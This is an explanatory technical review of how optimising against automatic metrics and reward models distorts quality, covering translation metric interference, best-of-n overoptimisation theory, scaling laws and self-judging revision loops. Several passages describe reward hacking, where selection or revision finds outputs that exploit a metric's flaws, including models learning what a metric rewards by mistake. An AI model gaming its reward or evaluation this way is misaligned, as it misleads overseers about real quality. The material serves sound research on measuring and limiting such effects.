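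*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that when one system writes more fluently and another is more faithful to the source, a metric can match human judgement on only one of those qualities. A system optimised for that metric will then inherit its bias. Metrics are also weak on unfamiliar subjects. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026), they reached an agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 on chemistry texts, compared with 0.96 for human raters.

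### What changes when the metric chooses the output

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave the first formal definition of metric interference. In ordinary evaluation, a metric M takes a source text x, the system's output h(x) and a human reference r, and estimates the output's quality:

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

If a metric M′ has helped to shape the output, this becomes

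q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or a metric that shares some of M's errors. In either case, the estimate q̂ now partly reflects how heavily the system optimized for a high score.

The interference is direct if the system uses the metric, M, to choose among outputs while it is running, as in best-of-n or ProMiSe. It is indirect if the metric affects the model's weights, θ, for instance through the selection of training data, so that the output for an input x is h(x; θ(M)).

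Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to do more damage than indirect interference, and mostly found that it did. To test the indirect kind, they trained copies of a small model, Gemma-2B, each on 80,000 examples that a different metric had selected from 10 million. Each metric tended to give the best scores to the model trained on its own selection, but selected data led to better scores than random data on most metrics. English to German was an exception, where selecting data with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from 61.23 to 63.00 but lowered COMET from 69.34 to 65.46 and chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, from 50.75 to 39.61.

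For direct interference, they used minimum Bayes risk decoding, a common way to pick one translation out of many. The model first translates the same sentence several times. The procedure then takes one translation and scores it against each of the translations in the set, as if they were human references. It does this for all of them, and the translation with the highest average score wins:

chosen translation = the h that maximises (1/n) Σⱼ M(h, yⱼ)

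Here y₁ to yₙ are the model's own translations. The method favours the translation most similar to the others, as measured by the metric. This protects against one-off errors, but if most of the translations contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably will too.

Pombal and colleagues had Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, write 20 candidates per sentence in the version with 7 billion parameters. They compared the chosen translations with greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation and always takes the most probable next word. These are the results for English to Chinese:

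| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| Chosen by chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| Chosen by COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Choosing translations by their COMET score raised that score by 1.16 points. If COMET had not guided the output, a gain of that size would suggest that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.48 points and BLEU by 4.25, drops that on their own would suggest the translations had become much worse. Even BLEURT, which is a learned metric like COMET, fell slightly.

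The pattern was similar with 50 candidates and with a model ten times the size. With 50 candidates from the smaller model, COMET rose further, to 88.72, and chrF was 40.35, slightly higher than with 20. These scores give no sign that choosing from 50 candidates instead of 20 made the disagreement worse.

LLM judges showed the same bias towards their own choices. In Chinese to English, selecting translations with Prometheus, an open model trained to grade text, raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, rated these translations slightly above the greedy ones (−5.99 against −6.07), so it would not have revealed the drop in the other two metrics. Selecting with COMET instead raised both judges' scores.

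### The distortion in individual sentences

Pombal and colleagues compared COMET and chrF sentence by sentence, because averages don't show whether every translation changed a little or a few changed a lot. They began with two Tower models of different sizes, both using greedy decoding, so that no metric had influenced either. COMET and chrF agreed on which model's translation was better for more than 70% of sentences.

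They then compared the smaller model's greedy translations with the ones selected using COMET. The two metrics still agreed on about 63% of sentences, but in roughly a third, the new translation scored higher on COMET and lower on chrF. The relationship between the metrics had also shifted, so that where chrF was unchanged, COMET was on average almost two points higher.

The comparison with human scores is more important, because chrF itself could be wrong. Pombal and colleagues used English to Chinese translations from WMT24, the 2024 round of the annual translation competition. They took a large Tower model that had used COMET to choose its output, and GPT-4, which human raters rated best for this language pair. They measured each one's lead over four systems that had not used COMET, in both COMET and human scores. Tower's lead in COMET was again too large for its lead in human scores,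 much as it had been for chrF.

The competition's official results fit this. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tower came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but was among the winners in only 8 when people rated the translations. The organisers think this is probably because their automatic ranking also used COMET. Tower was still the most successful system that any participant entered, so it was a strong system even though its COMET scores overstated its quality.

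### Why a second metric can miss the problem

The usual precaution is to choose outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another, which works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues point out that most learned translation metrics have similar designs and training data, so they can easily share a bias. COMET's scores for individual sentences were also too high relative to chrF when BLEURT was used to choose the translations, though less so than when COMET was used.

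The correlation between two metrics on ordinary translations doesn't show whether one can safely evaluate output chosen by the other. On the English to Chinese test set, COMET's correlation was 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and only 0.41 with the reference-free version of xCOMET. Yet when COMET chose the translations, the xCOMET score rose from 84.31 to 85.58, while chrF fell. A correlation doesn't separate harmless agreement, where both metrics recognise good translations, from the harmful kind, where both overrate the same bad ones.

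*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) gives an example from Chinese. In the source text, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and can ship it in the afternoon. When either MetricX or xCOMET was used to choose the translation, the result said that the seller didn't have the item in stock. A human rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors and gave the greedy translation none. MetricX and xCOMET both gave the false translation a better score than the greedy one, so checking one metric's choice with the other would not have revealed the error. COMET and CometKiwi gave it a worse score than the greedy one.

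Kovacs and colleagues ran a large human evaluation to find out how common this is. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and used various metrics to pick one. Evaluators then used professional-style error marking to give each translation a penalty score, covering 400 passages in each of six language pairs. In general, translations picked with a single metric were no better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases they were significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other learned metrics. These cases included Chinese to English with MetricX and English to Malayalam with the reference-free version of MetricX.

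Translations chosen with a single metric tended to be more fluent in languages with a lot of training data and less accurate in most language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this is partly because metrics like MetricX don't use the source sentence when comparing candidates, so fluent but invented content can be selected if it appears in many of them. Only one person rated each translation, which makes individual scores less reliable, but the same person rated all versions of a passage.

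Combining metrics worked better. The most successful method ranked the 128 candidates by several metrics, both learned and word-matching, and took the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. In the shipping example, low scores from COMET and CometKiwi ruled out the false translation.

### When the falling score is the wrong one

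A fall in BLEU or chrF does not always mean a worse translation, because a good translator often chooses different words from the reference. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) show this in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They used a translation model to generate 1,000 candidates for each English sentence, chose among them with different metrics, and paid professional translators to mark the errors in the German results. Beam search, the standard method at the time, looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model.

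| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| By beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

Choosing translations by BLEURT lowered the BLEU score by almost nine points, but the translations got better. Major omissions fell from 18 to 7, and major errors in the choice of terms fell from 151 to 98. The human translation also had a lower BLEU score than the beam search output, although it was far better than anything the model produced. So the drop in chrF in Pombal and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that the translations chosen by COMET were worse.

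In the same study, the benefit of choosing by BLEURT depended on the candidates. The method had helped the larger translation model, but with a smaller one, professional translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6 even though BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5. Choosing by COMET-QE, a reference-free metric, was harmful even with the larger model. The COMET-QE score rose from 10.9 to 12.8 while the human rating fell from 4.47 to 3.44, and some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is partly protected against this because an unrelated sentence won't resemble the other candidates.

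In 2021 a single metric could clearly improve translations, but by 2024 it generally couldn't. Kovacs and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Earlier models wrote less fluently, and metrics were good at picking out the fluent candidates. Newer models are nearly always fluent, so choosing candidates this way now helps little, and the accuracy errors that come with it matter more.

### Choosing among up to 1,024 translations

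*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, with good results for selection and better precautions than most. It used best-of-n with up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, scored each candidate against the source sentence. The researchers excluded CometKiwi from the final evaluation and used several other metrics, including MetricX, xCOMET, BLEU and a version of chrF.

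For six pairs of widely used languages, the learned metrics kept rising all the way to 1,024 candidates. The word-matching and character-matching metrics rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then slipped a little. xCOMET comes from the same family as CometKiwi, so its rise is weak evidence. But four bilingual annotators also rated English to Japanese translations, on 50 passages for each model size:

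| Model size | Human score, one candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The reference translations scored 73.49. These large gains can be reconciled with Kovacs and colleagues' results because the two studies used different baselines. Kovacs and colleagues compared the chosen translations with greedy decoding, while Tan and colleagues compared them with a single random sample, at a setting that makes the model's word choices quite varied. Some of those samples will have been poor, and avoiding them would account for part of the improvement. The gains are also smallest for the two largest models, which is consistent with the idea that there is less to fix in strong models' output.

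The human ratings cover only one language pair and the two ends of the range, so they can't show whether quality was still rising at 1,024 candidates or had peaked earlier. It might peak because of how errors in the score behave under heavy selection.

When translating from English to Icelandic, the Qwen models write poor Icelandic and sometimes slip into Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, the learned metrics rose steadily, but BLEU and chrF fell sharply for every model except the largest. In one example, about the oversight of jails, the candidate chosen from 256 was part Icelandic and part Chinese. The one chosen from 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese, though probably a decent translation in that language. It scored 0.80 on CometKiwi, while the first attempt, in garbled Icelandic, scored 0.30.

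The learned metrics, which kept rising, matched human judgement in Japanese, but in Icelandic the cruder metrics, which fell, matched it better. Nobody could have known from the scores alone which metrics to trust, but the disagreement showed where a person needed to check the output.

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues tried to repair the interfering metric so that evaluators could keep using it. Their method, MintAdjust, uses the fact that interference changes how a metric relates to other metrics. It trains a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores, using only translations that COMET had no part in choosing. For the system that did use COMET, MintAdjust then replaces the actual COMET score with the predicted one. If a translation has a high COMET score that the other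 metrics don't support, the prediction will be lower.

No human ratings go into this, but they are needed to test whether it works. Pombal and colleagues used the WMT24 results for all 11 language pairs and looked at every comparison between the COMET-guided Tower system and a rival. Their main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, checks whether a metric is as confident as the human raters that one system beats another. For each pair of systems it is

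1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

where pₕ and pₘ are the p-values from statistical tests of that claim on the human ratings and on the metric's scores. The average over all pairs is 1 if the metric and the raters match perfectly.

| Metric | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

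Against all rival systems, the correction raised accuracy by a negligible 0.0001. Against the strong ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), it raised accuracy by 0.007, and more than half of that gain came from Japanese-to-Chinese translation, where accuracy rose only from 0.22 to 0.27. Results for individual translations were similar. There was no real difference overall and a small improvement among strong systems, from 0.4458 to 0.4551.

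Uncorrected COMET also did slightly better than xCOMET and MetricX, even though it had been used to select Tower's translations. Following the standard advice to switch to another learned metric would have made this evaluation a little worse.

Some other versions of MintAdjust did better. One used only metrics that compare the translation with a human reference, and learned from all the available systems that had not used COMET. This raised its accuracy against all rivals to 0.8656, a more worthwhile gain, but it was the best of 18 combinations tried on the same test data, so the gain may not hold on other data. With only chrF and similar metrics as inputs, accuracy was no higher than 0.65. The method is also inherently limited, because learned metrics that share COMET's bias will pass some of it on to the prediction.

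*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave the competition's automatic scores early. It warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output, and said that human evaluation would replace it. Human evaluation is expensive, and only half of the competition's 30 language pairs, which were part of a task covering 60 systems, had one, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

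## Why selecting for a score can lower true quality

In Tan and colleagues' translation experiment, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates, a method called best-of-n, improved the Japanese translations, but for one Icelandic sentence it selected a text almost entirely in Chinese. The procedure was the same both times, but the reasons some candidates scored higher than others were different. For best-of-n, it is now fairly clear which scoring errors only make the results disappointing and which make them worse. Loops that revise their outputs start from the same problem but are harder to analyse.

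### The winner's curse

Suppose several companies bid for an oil field whose value none of them knows. Each estimates the value, and the company with the highest estimate wins. It has probably paid too much, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest of many estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that it also affects best-of-n. The highest-scoring output is probably good, but its score probably overstates its quality, and a larger n gives more chances for a large error.

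A small model shows the size of the effect. Let the true quality X of a model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric adds an independent error Z with the same distribution, so the proxy score is S = X + Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with score s. When both means are zero, it is

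E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1 here, so the expected quality is half the score.

Scores have a standard deviation of √2. If mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the expected score of the chosen output is √2 · mₙ and its expected true quality is half of that, or mₙ/√2.

| n | mₙ | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
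|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

The proxy score rises twice as much as true quality, so the gap between them keeps widening. But with errors of this kind, more selection always improves true quality.

### A rare flaw at the top of the ranking

Now suppose that 1% of the model's outputs are exploits, which always score higher than any ordinary output but have a true quality of −3. Only about one ordinary output in 740 is that bad. An LLM judge could be exploited this way if it gave full marks to any answer containing a certain phrase.

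Best-of-n returns an ordinary output only if all n candidates are ordinary, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it returns an exploit. The expected true quality is therefore

0.99ⁿ · mₙ/√2 − 3 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

With eight candidates, the chance that all are ordinary is 0.9227. Ordinary outputs contribute 0.9227 × 1.007 = 0.929, and exploits contribute 0.0773 × (−3) = −0.232, for a total of 0.697.

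| n | Chance of no exploit | From ordinary outputs | From exploits | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9606 | 0.699 | −0.118 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.9227 | 0.929 | −0.232 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.8515 | 1.063 | −0.446 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.5256 | 0.871 | −1.423 | −0.55 |

As the number of candidates grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about nine candidates. All of its gain is gone by about 40, and with thousands of candidates, true quality approaches −3.

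Ordinary testing would barely reveal this flaw. The metric ranks 75% of random pairs of outputs correctly without the exploits and about 73.5% with them, because only one pair in fifty contains an exploit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this as a blind spot in how developers grade reward models. The usual benchmarks average over the whole range of scores, but when the highest-scoring of 64 candidates is chosen, it comes from the top 1% of that range nearly half the time.

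### Why calibration doesn't matter to best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Compressing them all into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 doesn't change which output is selected, as long as their order stays the same. The simplest case, from Wahi, is a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but selecting by the proxy gives the same output as selecting by the true reward. A proxy that ranks outputs correctly therefore causes no decline in true quality, even if it is badly calibrated, meaning that its scores are far from the true values.

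Gui and colleagues prove that the average true quality of best-of-n outputs never declines as n grows, as long as outputs with higher scores are not worse on average. The metric with normal errors meets this condition even though it misorders a quarter of all pairs. The metric with exploits fails it only at the highest scores.

Calibration matters to a loop that stops at a fixed threshold, as ProMiSe does. An inflated score would end such a loop too early, even if the metric ranked every answer correctly.

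### Measuring how far selection moves the output

Choosing the best of 64 outputs changes what users see much more than choosing the better of two. Researchers usually express the size of this change as a KL divergence. If an output y has probability p(y) under the original model and q(y) after selection, the divergence is

KL = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability after selection and its probability before, taken over the outputs that selection returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

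Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In ordinary generation, every position is equally likely. The best of n outputs lies at or below position u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

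The result is 1.20 nats for n = 8, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so increasing the result much further takes a very large number of samples.

This calculation assumes that no single output has a substantial probability. In general the formula is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. A model that can give only two answers, each half the time, cannot move by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another upper bound that covers such cases by accounting for the chosen output's original probability.

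### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure overoptimisation in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of the labels, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

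They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rose above its starting point by

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that rises to a peak gain of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats.

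Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Selection improved the answers less when a 6-billion-parameter model wrote them than when a 1.2-billion-parameter model did, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models.

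The two parts of the formula roughly match the two kinds of error in the worked example. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to noise, which makes the true gain smaller than the proxy's. They think the β term comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

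These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less orderly. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly above the sponge's.

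That last rating also shows the main limit of the design. The gold model is a reward model with its own biases, so the experiment measures how far one model's scores depart from another's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The fitted numbers come from GPT-3-era models, but later work still uses the design and the square root of KL.

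### When true quality turns down

The 2022 curves describe what happened in one set of experiments. In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues proved a theorem meant to show that nothing much more complicated could happen. It has three assumptions:

- The selection method has a single setting, such as n. Raising it makes any higher-scoring output more likely relative to any lower-scoring one. For best-of-n, going from n₁ to n₂ candidates multiplies the density at position u by (n₂/n₁)·uⁿ²⁻ⁿ¹, which increases with u.
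- The rate at which the logarithm of an output's probability changes with the setting is itself higher for higher-scoring outputs. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + log u.
- True quality has an upper and a lower limit.

The theorem's conclusion is that expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The reasoning starts from the slope of the curve. If r(u) is the true quality at position u, then

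change in expected true quality per unit of n = E[r(u) · (1/n + log u)]

The bracket is negative for low positions and positive for high ones, and it changes sign at u = e^(−1/n). Raising n therefore moves probability from outputs below this point to outputs above it. At n = 1 the point is 0.37, so most of the lost probability comes from poor outputs. At n = 64 it is 0.98, so very good outputs now lose probability to those with the very highest scores. If quality rises with the score and then falls near the top, raising n improves average quality up to some value of n, and every increase beyond that lowers it.

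That leaves four patterns:

| Pattern | Khalaf and colleagues' term | A few more candidates | Many more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Monotonic improvement | Help | Help |
| Gain, then loss | Reward hacking | Help | Hurt |
| Loss, then gain | Reward grokking | Hurt | Help |
| Immediate loss | Immediate decline | Hurt | Hurt |

The worked example with exploits follows the second pattern. Khalaf and colleagues produced the same pattern with 60,000 model-written answers to one prompt, by making the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top-scoring answers. (They also offer a tool called HedgeTune for finding the peak, and a softened form of selection.)

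However, the theorem as stated is too strong. Its proof applies a result about fixed functions to a product that changes with n. Gui and colleagues' 2026 version makes a more careful claim about the calibration curve, which plots average true quality against score rank. It proves that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than the calibration curve, though selection can remove some. If the calibration curve has a single turning point, the four patterns are the only possibilities.

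If true quality rises and falls several times as the score increases, expected quality can also rise and fall several times as the number of candidates grows. Suppose answers are either good (1) or bad (0). The lower half of the ranking is bad, the rest is good up to the top 2%, and the top 2% is bad except for the best-scoring 0.01%, which is good. The expected quality of the top-scoring answer is then 0.48 with one candidate, 0.87 with five, 0.04 with 200 and 0.99 with 50,000. Nobody would design a metric like this, but Gui and colleagues note that averaging over easy and hard questions, whose quality curves peak at different ranks, can produce a curve with several turns.

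### Which errors cause a decline

An output with an extremely high score may be excellent and slightly overrated, or ordinary and hugely overrated. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge errors are so much rarer than moderate ones that the first explanation is far more likely, and true quality keeps rising with n, the number of candidate outputs. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues show that in this case expected quality eventually falls back to that of a random output. In the intermediate case, where the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, quality levels off.

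These results assume that the error doesn't depend on quality. If the scores of bad outputs vary more than those of good ones, best-of-n can do worse than random choice even when errors are normally distributed, because the highest scores belong mostly to bad outputs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, quality declined even though the metric ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for answers that are simply right or wrong. A second candidate helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many candidates, only the highest scores in each group matter. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard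 deviation σ_w. Accuracy rises and then falls if right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A developer who tried up to 100 candidates would probably see only improvement in the second case, and might wrongly conclude that the metric was safe at any n. (Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale, so the peak itself may lie elsewhere.)

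Gui and colleagues examined 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. This suggests that such failures are uncommon when n is small. But a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000, and a pool of 32 answers can't reveal it.

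Whether selecting with a reward model lowers accuracy can also depend on the model's input. In another test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model called Tulu. When Tulu was given the problem with each answer, accuracy did not clearly decline. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower by n = 256. Replacing the missing problem with a placeholder removed the clear decline, so the problem's absence was not the whole cause. The change in conversation format probably contributed.

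### How much improvement the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found a clean relationship between the gold score and KL divergence, but not between the gold score and the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the gain in true quality from optimisation can't exceed a constant times

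√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference comparisons available to train the proxy, and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the original model that the developer allows. The full bound is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the model's responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The theory assumes that true quality is normally distributed among the model's responses.

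The part with K limits how much any optimiser can raise average quality, even if it knows true quality perfectly. Shifting a normal distribution up by x standard deviations produces a KL divergence of x²/2 nats from the original, and no other change with the same divergence raises the average more. A divergence of K nats can therefore raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which explains the square root in the 2022 laws.

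The term containing M reflects the limited information in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the data yields only average quality in expectation. Even if the optimiser could learn the exact quality of every response in the comparisons, it could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)).

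The lower of the two limits applies. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons (M) and one response in a thousand suits a given prompt (p = 0.001). Then log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, and best-of-n reaches 6.4 nats at about 1,600 candidates. Optimising further can't raise the limit on the gain. Collecting more data can, but slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

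Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the bound by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which is enough to rank them all. In the long run, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound, even if the preference labels are noisy.

To test the law, the researchers repeated the 2022 design with newer models. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the peak gold score for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

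The returns to data seem to be roughly logarithmic. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in log M without it explained 99.0% of the variation. With noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong, this simpler curve fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root had a small but statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies. The experiment also tested only the data part of the law, because taking the peak over n removes the KL budget from the comparison.

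The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy scores each response at the average true quality implied by the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers expected true quality. The reversals in the earlier experiments must therefore come from proxies whose scores depart from that average, for instance by extending a pattern to responses where it no longer holds.

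### What changes when a model revises

All of this mathematics assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A refinement loop breaks that assumption in its first round, because the model conditions each revision on the previous version and often on the feedback on it.

Revising with feedback can make a model much more likely to reach a flaw in the metric than sampling alone. If one output in a million is an exploit, best-of-64 will find one about six times in 100,000 attempts. In the bridge example, a first draft would hardly ever copy the whole notice, but feedback could lead the model to do so in a round or two. A model that reads comments from the metric may learn within a few steps what the metric rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

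The formula log n − (n − 1)/n doesn't apply to revisions either, and a low KL divergence is no guarantee of safety. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. The example with exploits makes this concrete. Suppose a reviser turns half of all outputs into exploits and leaves the rest as they were. The KL divergence is

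0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats

which is about the same as for best-of-12. But best-of-12 yields an expected true quality of 0.68, and the reviser yields −1.5.

Unlike increasing n, adding a round of revision doesn't necessarily shift probability smoothly towards higher scores, since it may fix one problem and introduce another. True quality can therefore rise and fall several times, and a drop after round two doesn't prove that round three will be worse.

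Revision can also do better than selection. Best-of-n can only choose among outputs the model wrote without feedback, whereas an error message may lead the model to a correct program that it would almost never have written otherwise. Feedback makes both the real solution and the metric's flaw easier to find, and which one the model finds first depends on the feedback and the task.

The result about correct rankings also holds for a revision loop, but under a stricter condition. If a metric ranks every pair of versions correctly and the loop accepts only higher-scoring ones, true quality cannot fall, whatever the source of the revisions. For best-of-n, it was enough that average quality did not fall as the score rose among the model's ordinary outputs. That is not enough for a loop, because revisions are not ordinary outputs. A draft that scores 0.9 unaided may differ greatly in quality from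 one that reaches 0.9 after three rounds of feedback. A developer who has checked a metric only on first drafts therefore doesn't yet know how well it ranks revised ones.

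## When the same model writes and judges

The same language model can generate and evaluate the text in a refinement loop. If the model overrates a certain kind of writing, it may produce that writing and then reward it. Unlike an ordinary reader, the judge has usually also read the earlier drafts and its own comments on them. The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues is the clearest test of how this affects the judge's scores, because people rated the essays too.

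### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays from 2019 college applications, which were almost certainly written without language models. In each round, a model acting as judge commented on the current essay and scored it, and the same model, acting as author, rewrote it in response. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. One set of runs used GPT-3.5 and another used GPT-4.

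The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on four rubric items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, detail and style. It also gave an overall score. The researchers showed the author either one or three previous rounds, and did the same for the judge, which made four combinations. With 23 essays, each model produced 92 series of essays.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators to produce the human scores. All were native English speakers with a humanities background who had passed a trial round. Three of them rated each essay using the rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

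A third scorer used the same model as the loop's judge but saw only one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions. Because the two judges differ only in whether they see the history, comparing their scores isolates its effect. The judge without the history reads exactly what the annotators read, so comparing its scores with theirs shows the effect of replacing people with a model.

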